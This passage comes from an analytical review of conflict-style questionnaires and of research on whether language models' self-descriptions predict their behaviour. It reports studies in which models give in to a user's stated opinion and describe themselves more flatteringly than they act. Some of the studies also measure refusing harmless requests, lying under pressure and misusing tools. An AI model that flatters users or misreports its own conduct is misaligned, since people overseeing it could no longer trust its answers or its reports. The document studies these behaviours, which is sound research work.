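The dual-concern model is a theory of motives, so it could be correct even if every questionnaire were poor. The main evidence for it comes from *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000), which pooled 28 studies. It compared negotiators with a prosocial motive, who care about both sides' outcomes, and negotiators with an egoistic motive, who care about their own. It also grouped studies by the negotiators' resistance to yielding, or unwillingness to concede, which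 corresponds to concern for self in the model.

The comparison tested two theories. In Morton Deutsch's 1973 theory of cooperation and competition, a cooperative motive is the main route to problem solving and good joint results. Pruitt and Rubin's model predicts that a prosocial motive is not enough, because negotiators who care about each other but hold no firm position will give in too early.

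The land sale shows why. Suppose the landowner and the hotel owner like each other and neither minds conceding. They meet halfway on the risk and the handover date, for a joint value of 10. Now suppose the landowner's family will reject any deal that leaves them with the soil risk, and the hotel owner's investors insist on an early opening. Neither side can now accept meeting halfway on both issues. If they still want each other to do well, they have a reason to look for the trade with a joint value of 16.

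In the pooled results, prosocial negotiators were less contentious, did more problem solving and achieved higher joint outcomes than egoistic ones, but only when resistance to yielding was high or unknown. The result for unknown resistance is harder to interpret. It fits the dual-concern model if ordinary negotiators arrive with some resistance, which seems likely for people who have a role and a target to defend. But that is an assumption, because those studies did not establish the level of resistance.

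Results also varied with whether participants came from a class exercise or a participant pool, whether the study had been published, and how researchers treated pairs who failed to agree. This last choice could matter a lot, because firm negotiators may walk away more often. For example, if three-quarters of firm pairs reach a deal worth 16 and the rest reach no deal, their average joint value is 12 when researchers count the failures as zero and 16 when they exclude them.

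None of this validates the TKI, the ROCI-II or the DUTCH, because the meta-analysis compared motives, while a profile of the five styles describes habits. A researcher would have to show that people with high collaborating scores care about both their own and the other side's outcomes when the stakes are real, and there was no sign of that in the role-play. Similarly, Johnson and Hall's third study tested a questionnaire, so its disappointing results give little reason to doubt the theory of motives.

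The map itself has some separate support. In *Sternberg's Styles of Handling Interpersonal Conflict*, van de Vliert (1990) reanalysed data that the psychologist Robert Sternberg had collected for a different classification of styles, and confirmed two dimensions that Thomas had identified, which run along the diagonals of the plane. The integrative dimension runs from avoiding to collaborating and reflects how far the parties satisfy their concerns overall. The distributive dimension runs from accommodating to competing and reflects whose wishes prevail. Involving outsiders, one of Sternberg's styles, scored high on the distributive dimension and low on the integrative one. Van de Vliert called this a "Pyrrhic victory", in which someone gets their way but little good comes of it.

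Van de Vliert also concluded that researchers should treat a style as a broad pattern of tendencies rather than a single tendency. This describes styles more realistically but makes them harder to test on any single occasion.

### Habits that are meant to change

Teachers of negotiation have less need for a questionnaire that predicts behaviour. Shell (2001), in *Bargaining Styles and Negotiation*, recommends the TKI based on long use with executives at the Wharton School. It is easy to administer, its paired statements are relatively free of social desirability bias, and its styles match concepts that negotiation scholars already use. Shell also reports that students' TKI styles agreed significantly with how they saw their own behaviour across a set of simulated negotiations.

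That agreement is between two self-perceptions, so we can't use it to answer the question Johnson and Hall put to their role-players. This matters less for Shell's purpose. A student who sees their own habits in the profile has something to discuss and perhaps to work on, and the teacher can challenge the profile if the class saw the student behave differently.

Kilmann goes further and presents change as the purpose of the test. In The Myers-Briggs Company's *TKI Author Insights*, he writes that people who discover which modes they overuse or underuse can learn to choose the right one for the situation. If a landowner sees a high accommodating score and resolves to hold out over the soil risk next time, the test has served that purpose, but their old profile now predicts their behavior less well.

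In *The Role of Bargaining Style in Public Company Audits*, Hermanson, Schulzke and Shell (2003) define a style as an involuntary, natural tendency and a strategy as a conscious decision about a particular negotiation. They imagine an auditor who must persuade a client's combative finance chief to disclose something awkward. She can decide to be assertive, but if she naturally dislikes confrontation, she is less likely to succeed and may not raise the matter at all.

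Hermanson and colleagues compared the TKI scores of 82 accounting students and 58 executives on an MBA course, who stood in for auditors and managers. The students scored lower than the executives on competing and collaborating and higher on avoiding and accommodating. Hermanson and colleagues infer that auditors may be at a disadvantage against their clients, but they did not observe any audit negotiations. Seniority was only weakly related to style in Schaubhut's sample of 8,000 employees, where organizational level, from entry level to top executive, explained less than 3% of the variation in any of the five scores.

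Separating style from strategy also makes the questionnaires harder to test. If a landowner with an accommodating profile gives way, the behavior can be attributed to style, and if they stand firm, to strategy, so neither outcome can count against the profile. In the doctoral thesis *Conflict Style is not a Label*, Kelly makes a related criticism of organizations' common practice of measuring style only once. This treats style as a fixed trait, but people may show different styles at different times and in different circumstances.

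The defence has more force when it makes a definite claim about frequency. If a profile describes how often someone uses each style, then a single role-play is a harsh test, because much of what happens in one conflict is peculiar to that conflict. Averaging over several conflicts reduces this noise. Suppose a score correlates at *r* with behaviour in any one conflict, and behaviour in one conflict correlates at *c* with behaviour in another. The score's correlation with average behaviour over *k* conflicts is then

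*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)).

If questionnaire scores correlate at 0.2 with behavior in a single conflict, and behavior in any two conflicts also correlates at 0.2, the scores will correlate at 0.37 with average behavior across nine conflicts. Johnson and Hall's participants chose responses to nine vignettes but acted out a conflict in only one study, so averaging alone could explain some of the gap between their written and acted results. Repeating the role-play with several partners and several disputes would show how much of the gap it explains.

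Averaging can strengthen a correlation that already exists, but a correlation of zero stays zero however many conflicts the researcher observes. It also doesn't help a family with one plot of land to sell, who need to know how their negotiator will behave in that sale, where the correlation is still 0.2.

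## How do language models describe their own way of handling conflict?

No published study appears to have given the TKI, the ROCI-II or the DUTCH to a language model and reported the scores, so nobody seems to have compared a model's scores with the way it negotiates. Researchers have mostly used the five styles as instructions instead. *SoCRATES* (2026), a test of AI mediators, adds a line telling simulated disputants to compete, avoid or accommodate, and *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* assigned all five styles. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) comes closer to a questionnaire. Models read interpersonal dilemmas and choose among confrontation, disengagement and redirection, but these responses don't map neatly onto the five styles.

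The evidence on how models describe their handling of conflict is therefore indirect. Some of it comes from studies in which researchers sorted models' open-ended answers to written dilemmas into the five styles. The rest comes from questionnaires on related subjects, such as agreeableness and dominance.

### Free answers to Indonesian dilemmas

*Pancasila-Dilemmas* started with 279,362 headlines that the Indonesian news site Kompas published in 2024. After near-duplicates were removed, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out headlines that suggested a clash of values. For each one, it wrote a short neutral scenario, a question and four possible actions, following instructions to make every action plausible and none obviously right or wrong. Two native speakers proofread the results and rejected 241, which left 1,834 questions.

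The human respondents were 185 Indonesians aged 18 to 64, from eight regions and 17 ethnic groups. Five people answered each question by choosing one of the four actions, and they often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.19 depending on the value at stake, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Fifty models answered the same multiple-choice questions. In a separate test, models received the scenario and question without the options and wrote their own answers. GPT-4o-mini labelled each multiple-choice option and each free answer with one of the five styles. By these labels, collaborating often made up more than 75% of a model's answers, while people's choices were spread more evenly. GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-Max leaned most heavily towards collaborating. The paper interprets the models' pattern as a result of alignment, the training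 that steers models towards socially desirable, cooperative answers.

The models answered each question only once because randomness was switched off. With normal settings, a model that gave a collaborating answer might have given a compromising one on a second attempt.

### Choosing an option and writing an answer

The contrast between people and models is weaker than it looks, because a difference in answer format could produce much of it. The only human answers the paper describes are multiple-choice picks, while the models wrote freely. In 92.3% of the questions, the four options represent four different styles, leaving out one of the five. If each style is missing equally often, it is available in 80% of the questions, and a person who clicked at random would choose it 20% of the time. Someone determined to collaborate would have to take the collaborating option 94% of the times it appeared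 to reach 75% overall.

Writing freely removes this limit, but it also lets the writer skip the hard part. The answer can promise to bring everyone together and find a solution that respects all their interests, and nobody in the scenario can refuse. In the land sale, this would be like the landowner saying they want a deal that works for both sides, which is easy to say and doesn't mention a price.

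People might well write like this too. Kilmann reports that social desirability bias averaged more than 90% on three older questionnaires about the same five styles. For a fair comparison, researchers could ask Indonesians for written answers in their own words, or count the styles of the options the models picked in the multiple-choice test. The paper reports neither, though the second would need no new human respondents.

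On the same multiple-choice questions, the models' answers were fairly ordinary. GPT-5.4, the best performer, chose the same option as 51.5% of the participants on average. Always choosing the most popular option would have matched 61.6% of them. If people used the letters A to D about equally often, the kappa values imply that two participants agreed only 38% to 40% of the time, less often than GPT-5.4 agreed with them. GPT-5.4 may still have picked collaborating options more often than people did, but these figures don't suggest that its choices were as lopsided as the free answers.

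The instructions also favoured collaboration. For the free answers, models had to take the position of an Indonesian citizen who practises the values of Pancasila, which are religion, humanity, unity, democracy and social justice. Including unity in the role strongly encourages a collaborating answer, and the paper reports no free answers without the role. The researchers ran the multiple-choice test with and without the role, and its effect varied between models. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average match with participants from 42% to 50% but lowered GPT-5.4's from 51.5% to 50.3%.

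The paper reports no human check of GPT-4o-mini's labels, which adds further uncertainty. Researchers did such a check for *ConInstruct* (2025), a study of how models respond to contradictory instructions. They had GPT-4o label 3,600 responses, then labelled 400 by hand and got the same result for 98%. Telling collaborating from compromising is probably harder, since a polite answer that mentions everyone's interests can look like either. Still, mistakes would have to be very common to explain the whole result. If half of a model's answers were collaborating, GPT-4o-mini would have to mislabel half of the others as collaborating to report 75%.

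Some scenarios may also fit the styles badly. In the labelling scheme, competing means enforcing strict rules and accommodating means prioritizing empathy. An official who enforces a rule against villagers may have no personal stake, so choosing that action is weak evidence of how hard someone would press their own aims.

Two models with extra training on Southeast Asian text, SeaLLMs-v3-7B and Sahabat-AI, gave more avoiding and competing answers and came closer to the human distribution. The paper attributes this to their regional training. Both models are also small, with about 7 and 9 billion parameters, so their size could partly explain the result.

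These percentages are not TKI scores. Each style appears in only 12 of the TKI's 30 pairs, so no style can receive more than 40% of the points. Kilmann warns in *Which Conflict Mode Is Used Most Frequently?* that the TKI does not measure absolute frequencies that anyone could meaningfully add up or average across people. Comparing a model's 75% with the norms for American employees would therefore be a mistake.

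### Agreeable self-descriptions

Researchers can ask models about themselves more directly with personality and attitude questionnaires. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven such questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told them to answer as an AI. Each model completed the whole set five times in English and five times in Chinese. Most models described themselves as agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, and disagreed with statements that favoured some social groups dominating others. Kimi-K2 endorsed such dominance more than the other models did.

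This pattern would predict a low competing score on a conflict questionnaire if models resembled people, because Tehrani and Yamini found that agreeable people report less competing and more of the other four styles. But correlations between people's answers may not hold for models. Someone can also reject hierarchy between social groups and still bargain hard.

The models' answers were quite consistent. A statistical classifier using only the answers could identify which of the nine models had given them with 81% to 83% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. This rules out random answering, but it doesn't establish that the answers reflect a disposition, because a habit of answering questionnaires in a particular way can be just as stable.

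One such habit is choosing the answer that sounds best. When Okada and colleagues told nine models to make a good impression, every model's ratings moved in the flattering direction on all five personality traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With matched pairs of statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

The paired version has the same layout as the TKI, which is encouraging for giving the TKI to a model, provided the model also rates the two statements in each TKI pair as equally desirable. It may do so at least roughly, since Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 100 personality adjectives, and each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's. The ROCI-II and the DUTCH use rating scales, so a high collaborating score on either would deserve more suspicion than one on the TKI.

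The experiment measured how much the models' answers can change on request, but not how flattering their ordinary answers already are. Comparisons with people provide only weak evidence about that. In *Personality testing of large language models* (2024), people averaged 3.30 on a scale of honesty and humility, while the seven models, including GPT-4o, averaged between 3.85 and 4.91. These are older models, and the scores can't show whether they were unusually honest or only described themselves that way.

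### Sensitivity to wording and order

A consistent respondent who agrees with "I stand firm" should disagree with "I give in easily", but many models fail this kind of check. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared two profiles for each of 56 models, one based only on ordinary items and one on reverse-scored items, and found that the two often differed. On an index of response bias where zero means no bias, proprietary models averaged 0.23 and open-weight models averaged 0.48. Even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 showed substantial instability.

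The bias was larger on questionnaires about risk (0.51) than on personality tests (0.30), possibly because training data contains more about personality tests. Conflict questionnaires are also less common than personality tests, so the bias on them might be closer to 0.51, but this is a guess. The ROCI-II would not reveal the bias because it has no reverse-scored statements.

Wording can also make an item useless for telling models apart. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) presents 240 self-report statements written for language models. Its writers avoided words such as "always" and "never", as well as statements that ask a model to admit a fault, such as doing something "unnecessarily", because both draw uniform answers. By this logic, nearly every model would reject "I give in unnecessarily", while "I give in where others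 might hold out" could draw more varied answers.

Answers also varied with language in Shao and colleagues' study, where models tended to score higher on dominance and lower on agreeableness in Chinese than in English. When the researchers tried a second set of instructions in both languages, some models' scores changed noticeably. But they did this about two months after the first round, so updates to the models could account for part of the change.

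The order of the answer options can affect a model's scores even when the wording stays the same. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests for language models, describes research in which reordering the options significantly changed the scores of nearly all models in most cases. The order made little difference on TRAIT, a purpose-built personality test that the survey also describes, so careful design can reduce the problem. A simpler precaution is to ask every question with the options in both orders, as *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) does.

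Question order also affects some models' answers. In *CAPE* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo gave stable personality profiles whatever the order, but the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted significantly, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped together. Shao and colleagues prevented this by sending each item as a separate request, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. Anyone giving the TKI to a model could also send its 30 pairs separately.

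### Familiar tests

A model's training data may include a questionnaire, its scoring key and articles about what a good profile looks like. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, looked for signs of this in 21 models, using four popular questionnaires on personality, values and morality. When they blanked out the key word in each item, GPT-5 restored it 79% of the time, and the average for all models was 39%. The models averaged 0.94 out of 1 at naming the trait an item measures. When told to aim for a particular score on an item, GPT-5 missed by 0.1 points on average, while random answers would miss by about 1.7 to 2.2.

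Some of this doesn't require memory, since anyone who understands English can tell that "is talkative" has to do with extraversion. When Han and colleagues gave models a questionnaire's name and an item's number and asked them to reproduce the item, the results were on average no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait would have been. Results varied a good deal between models, however, and GPT-5's reproductions were much closer.

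Han and colleagues did not test the TKI, but it is also fairly easy to tell which style each of its statements describes. A model that can recognize the collaborating statement in a pair can pick it every time, even if the test was not in its training data. Rewriting the statements would therefore stop a model from relying on memorized wording, but not from recognizing the collaborating statement.

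### Answering as an AI or as a person

It is often unclear whom a model's answers describe. *Do Chatbots Exhibit Personality Traits?* (2025) gave a 50-item personality questionnaire to two versions each of ChatGPT and Gemini in May 2024, ten times in English and ten times in Polish. The researchers asked the chatbots to answer "according to who or what you are", then asked whether the answers described the chatbot itself. The chatbots often replied that the answers described a typical human, and then produced a different set.

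When ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced answered as a typical human, their answers did not differ significantly from published human averages. When they answered as AI, they described themselves as less agreeable and less extraverted, but more conscientious and emotionally stable. The researchers kept asking until the chatbot confirmed that it was answering as itself, so the answers given as AI may partly reflect the repeated questioning. Although these chatbots are now old, a newer model asked the ROCI-II's questions about conflicts with a supervisor could still answer as an imagined employee, and its profile would then be an estimate of how employees behave.

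Telling a model to answer as an AI makes the task clearer but leaves some items without a valid answer. In Shao and colleagues' study, 13.3% of items still had none after up to five attempts. The rate was 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Some models refused, some replied that the item didn't apply to an AI, and some gave answers that fitted none of the options. The rate also varied by scale. It was 25% and 36% on the two extraversion scales but less than 3.4% on dominance.

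On the TKI, a rate of 13.3% would leave about four of the 30 pairs blank, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rate would leave about 11. The five scores would add up to 26 or 19 instead of 30. If the blanks were concentrated in pairs with an avoiding statement, the avoiding score would fall even though the model had not chosen another style over it in those pairs. Repeating the question until the model picks a statement completes the questionnaire, but it makes reluctance to answer look like a preference. Researchers who give the TKI to a model should therefore report which pairs it left blank and how many attempts the others took.

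## Do a model's answers about itself predict what it does?

The models in Shao and colleagues' study answered consistently, but consistent answers can still be inaccurate. Since 2025, several studies have directly compared models' answers with their behaviour. These studies tested behaviours such as taking risks, refusing requests and giving in to a user's opinion. They didn't test conflict styles or negotiation, so applying their results to conflict styles is an inference.

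"Predict" can mean two things in this research. It can mean that a model with firmer questionnaire answers than another model also negotiates more firmly, which researchers test by comparing models with each other. A family choosing between two agents to sell its land wants to know this. It can also mean that a single model holds out longer on occasions when its answers are firmer, which researchers test by comparing its answers and behaviour under different settings. A family that already has an agent may want to know this.

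### Stable answers, unpredictable behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation (self-control in pursuit of a goal). The models ranged from a small one with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered 27 times, three times for each combination of three general instructions and three levels of randomness.

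For six of the models, the researchers could also test an earlier version that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. This training reduced the variability of the models' self-descriptions by 40% on the Big Five and 45% on self-regulation, and the models scored as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Their traits also correlated more as they do in people, with self-regulation rising with conscientiousness and falling with neuroticism.

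The 12 models then did four tasks adapted from psychology:

- In a card game, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would cost them points.
- They sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" between two social groups, which shows how far they follow stereotypes.
- They answered general-knowledge questions and gave their confidence twice, once with the answer and once on reviewing it.
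- They judged moral dilemmas, then judged them again after a user had stated the opposite opinion. Switching to the user's side counted as sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's views.

Research on people gives an expected direction for many of the links between a trait and a task. Agreeable people, for example, tend to conform more. In the models, only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the human direction. Chance alone would make about 5% significant, so the answers may carry some information. But interpreting them like a person's answers would give the wrong direction about half the time. The largest models did somewhat better, with 64% of links in the human direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above the 50% expected by chance.

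Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had received this instruction by about 50. The same rise in sycophancy barely changed the odds, though the effect was statistically significant for at least one of the three wordings of the instruction.

This evidence does not settle whether self-reports predict behaviour, for two reasons. First, the Big Five questionnaire is about human personality, and even among people a broad trait rarely correlates with a specific behaviour at more than 0.20. Second, when looking for links within a single model, if the model describes itself in nearly the same way under every setting, the small remaining differences may be noise, which can't predict anything.

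Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), much the same team, later measured this noise in 11 models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They had each model complete a Big Five questionnaire in two different conversations under matching settings. Within a model, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the trait. With so little repeatable variation, the scores could hardly have predicted behaviour in another conversation, even if the model's average profile described it well.

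### Questions written for language models

Comparing models with each other avoids the noise problem, because their average scores differ reliably. Contreras compared 25 models from 17 developers in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, and replaced the human questionnaire with one about language models' habits, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing with users. It has 240 statements and 60 short scenarios with four possible responses each. Each model answered every item 30 times, always in a new conversation.

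Contreras did not decide in advance which statements belonged together. Factor analysis grouped the ones that models tended to endorse together, and 100 statements survived in five scales:

| Scale | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages with the request |
| Deference | Stays within the instructions and withholds its own judgement |
| Guardedness | Is cautious about ambiguous requests and often refuses them |
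| Boldness | Gives original, confident and opinionated answers |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help |

These scales have excellent reliability by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 on each, and models' scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more with their scores from the last 15.

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, and collected five responses to each from every model, 2,500 in all. 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses on the same five qualities, and three language models rated the full set. The models' self-reports had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

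Careless rating can't explain a figure as low as 0.09. The human ratings correlated with the AI judges' ratings at 0.51, so both groups were picking up real differences between models. Given how repeatable the human ratings were, even a perfect questionnaire could have reached only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the scale, but that is still far higher.

The gap between self-reports and people's ratings is clearest for guardedness because people rated it more reliably than any other quality. The correlation between the two was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average. An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation, which disappeared when Contreras corrected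 a mistake in how some items counted towards the scales.

These results weaken the objection to *The Personality Illusion* that "agreeable" and "neurotic" are words for people. On that view, a model might know its own habits well and still have no useful way to answer such questions. Contreras's statements describe things models visibly do, and the raters judged the same qualities in the responses. If the vocabulary had been the main obstacle, removing it should have noticeably improved self-report.

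The defence could still be right, however. Many of the 25 models are closely related, and a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40. Twenty requests may also be too few to reveal every habit. On the four requests meant to elicit caution, the correlation for guardedness rose to 0.35, but it was based on few ratings and its interval included zero.

The new questionnaire also kept the old 1-to-5 ratings of statements. When the scenarios covered the same habits as the statements, the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Models may answer surveys differently from everything else. A model's TKI score could therefore disagree with a count of the styles in its free answers to dilemmas, even before anyone compares either with how it negotiates.

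Verbosity was the partial exception. Self-report correlated with human ratings at 0.40, about 71% of the highest value the ratings allowed. The interval was wide, from −0.18 to 0.70, but when Contreras compared the models separately on each of the 20 requests, verbosity was the only scale with a reliably positive link. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words in a response (0.12), so the result doesn't show that models can report habits that anyone could count. The scale seems to track whether readers feel that a model adds things they didn't ask for.

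The scale closest to a conflict style is deference, which somewhat resembles accommodating. Every model rejected the deferential statements, with average scores between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5, and self-reports correlated with human ratings at −0.10. This is weak evidence for or against the accuracy of self-reports, because people and AI judges barely agreed on which models were deferential (0.25). Whether a response gives way or simply does what the user asked is often a matter of opinion, though in a negotiation a researcher can at least count the concessions.

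Contreras's results also matter for studies that use one language model to label another's conflict style. On responsiveness, self-report correlated with AI judges' ratings at 0.53 but with human ratings at only 0.18. The difference was barely statistically significant, and responsiveness was one of five scales. Response length and formatting did not explain the difference. AI judges and the models they rate may have learned similar patterns for how a helpful assistant sounds. A model that describes itself as collaborative could then seem to match that description mainly because the judge had similar training.

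### Asking about one specific behaviour

Contreras's scales fit language models but are still broad. A model may be cautious about medical questions and relaxed about legal ones, so it has no single right answer to a general question about caution. Among people, a stated intention to do a particular thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47, and predicts it far better than a personality trait does.

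Kocielnik and colleagues asked models questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which says that people's behaviour follows from their intentions. Those intentions depend on whether people think the behaviour is a good idea, feel that others expect it and believe they can do it. Each question specifies the behaviour, the task and the time. For the card game, one item begins "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently", and the model rates it from 1 to 7.

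The four tasks were the same as in *The Personality Illusion*. Every questionnaire came in two versions, each naming a different policy. In the card game the policies were avoiding losses and seeking gains, and in the moral dilemmas they were judging independently and deferring to the user when uncertain. The researchers scored how closely the model's behaviour matched the policy in its questionnaire. Nothing in the questionnaire indicated that a task would follow, and the task included no instruction to be consistent with the questionnaire answers.

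When self-report and behaviour were measured in the same conversation, they correlated at 0.40 on average across the card game, the moral dilemmas and the confidence task, close to the correlation between intentions and behaviour in humans. Big Five scores, also measured in the same conversation, did not predict behaviour. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task, three were significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the expected direction.

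The link between a model's answers and its behavior varied widely, even between models from the same developer. Averaged over all the tasks, it was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a single average for language models would be a poor guide to either.

Much of the 0.40 correlation comes from a difference between the two versions of the questionnaire. Models switched to the user's opinion in about 0% of dilemmas after answering questions about independent judgement, and in 43% after answering questions about deferring. If a model rated its intention to judge independently at 6 and its intention to defer at 4 (both numbers are invented), its behaviour would match the first intention in about 100% of dilemmas and the second in 43%. The stronger intention goes with the better match, so the correlation is positive even if small differences in intention within each version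 predict nothing.

To check for this, Kocielnik and colleagues compared each change in intention between the two versions with the change in behaviour. The correlation was −0.02 for sycophancy but 0.46 for the card game, even though the card game had the weakest link in the main analysis. The card game is therefore the best evidence that a model with a stronger intention does more of what it intends, at least within one conversation.

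### Common causes and priming

A model's answers about itself can match its behaviour for two reasons. Training may have given the model a stable tendency that shapes both. The questionnaire may also prime the behaviour. If the model takes it in the same conversation as the task, its context still includes the questions and its answers, which can influence its next decision much as an instruction would.

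Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questionnaire in one conversation and the task in another, to remove the priming and leave only the common cause. The table gives the correlation between self-report and behaviour for both arrangements. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one arrangement matched its behaviour in the other.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Repeatability of behaviour |
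|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in answers | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Most of the link between self-descriptions and behaviour remained for confidence, but it disappeared for sycophancy. The models described their sycophancy similarly in the two arrangements, with answers correlating at 0.59, but their behaviour changed. In a fresh conversation, they switched to the user's opinion in 55% of dilemmas, more often than after either version of the questionnaire. The reversal was almost complete for Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1.

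Kocielnik and colleagues also measured how far a change of policy in the questionnaire moved the answers and the behaviour. In the sycophancy task, it moved behaviour about eight times as far as the answers, which is what priming would produce. In the stereotyping task, it moved the answers about four times as far as the behaviour. Across the four tasks, the less the behaviour moved relative to the answers, the stronger the link between the two in separate conversations, whether positive or negative. With only four tasks, chance alone would produce such a perfect ordering one time in 24.

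The remaining links are less impressive than they look in the table. Models sorted words in a stereotyped way whatever the questionnaire was about, but they more readily said they intended to be unbiased than to go with their first intuition. A model that always behaves the same way and always endorses the nicer policy will automatically produce a negative correlation. Training may well have caused both habits, so "common cause" is a fair description. But the questionnaire adds little, because anyone who had watched the model do the task once could predict what it would do next time.

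Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the result for confidence is also provisional. The two confidence policies, giving well-calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable, aren't opposites, so the check that compares changes doesn't work for them. When the researchers combined all the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive link in separate conversations. For Qwen3 235B, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

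A questionnaire can prime a model even if it doesn't ask about the behaviour being tested. After answering the Big Five, which has no items on deferring to users, models switched to the user's opinion in 17% of dilemmas, compared with 55% in a fresh conversation. In the card game, they turned over 13.2 cards on average instead of 8.9. Since the trait scores predicted neither behaviour, answering the questionnaire seems to have mattered more than the particular answers. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that such questions draw the model's attention to traits and values. But the experiment didn't include an equally long text on an unrelated subject for comparison, so part of the effect could come from having any long exchange before the task.

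### Self-knowledge or general knowledge

A correct prediction doesn't prove that a model knows anything about itself. A new employee who has never negotiated could guess, from what most sellers do, that they will open with a high price.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour, using nine evaluations of tendencies such as caving in to pushback, misusing tools and lying under pressure. They measured how often a model did these things under different conditions and asked it to predict the rates. They then asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The answers about agents in general predicted the model's behaviour just as well as its answers about itself. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own answers did.

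This pattern did not detectably change with more capable models. Where their predictions improved, they seemed to have a better theory of how AI assistants behave, with no sign of better self-knowledge. Asking in the first person reliably made the answers more flattering, with models predicting less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This could teach them to make narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, and the improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviour.

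The models in Contreras's data may uniformly reject deference because they mostly describe what a good AI assistant is like. If so, their self-descriptions will resemble each other more than their behaviour does, and a family comparing two agents' similar profiles would learn little about which one gives way sooner.

Researchers could easily add the same control to a conflict questionnaire by asking a model to complete the TKI once for itself and once for a capable AI agent in general. If the two profiles predicted the model's negotiations equally well, its answers about itself would reflect general knowledge about AI agents, with no evidence of knowledge specific to that model.

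### A conflict questionnaire before a negotiation

If a researcher gives an agent the TKI and then has it sell the land in the same conversation, the agent's 30 choices are still in the text when the hotel owner makes an offer. An agent that has just picked the collaborating statement 12 times might ask about the opening date sooner than it otherwise would, which would make its profile seem to predict the negotiation well. But the family will use an agent that hasn't just answered a questionnaire, and that agent may behave differently.

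The Big Five result suggests that completing the TKI might itself make an agent firmer or more yielding, whatever it answers. If it reduced concessions as much as the Big Five reduced sycophancy, the researcher would overestimate how well the agent holds out, even if they ignored its scores.

Giving the questionnaire in a separate conversation removes both distortions, but the answers can then predict the agent's conduct only if that conduct is fairly stable from one negotiation to the next. It may not be, because conceding under pressure looks more like the sycophancy task than like sorting words, and sycophancy was the behaviour that depended most on what came earlier in the conversation. An opponent also adds new text at every turn, and Rhoades and Carnevale found that even people tend to match what the other side does.

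On the other hand, a negotiating agent's instructions usually set a limit, which gives it a reason to hold its position that a model judging a moral dilemma doesn't have. A landowner's agent with a firm minimum of three and a half million, for example, has a reason to refuse three million. This could make an agent's concessions steadier than its opinions. In the sycophancy task, the user stated a view once, nobody made a counteroffer and the model had nothing to lose by switching, so the result doesn't show how an agent would behave with a deal at stake.

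The wording of the questions also matters. TKI statements describe general habits, so they are closer in breadth to Big Five items than to the questions about planned behaviour. A more specific item for the land sale might be "I intend to stay at four million until the hotel owner improves the offer". Davis and colleagues' results with students also support asking about behaviour.

However, an item this specific comes close to telling the agent what to do. When specific questions were asked in the same conversation as the negotiation, they probably predicted behavior partly because they named a policy that the model then followed. To avoid this, a researcher has to ask the questions in one conversation and run the negotiation in another, where the evidence so far that answers predict behavior is much weaker.

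## Can the five styles be told apart in choices and negotiation records?

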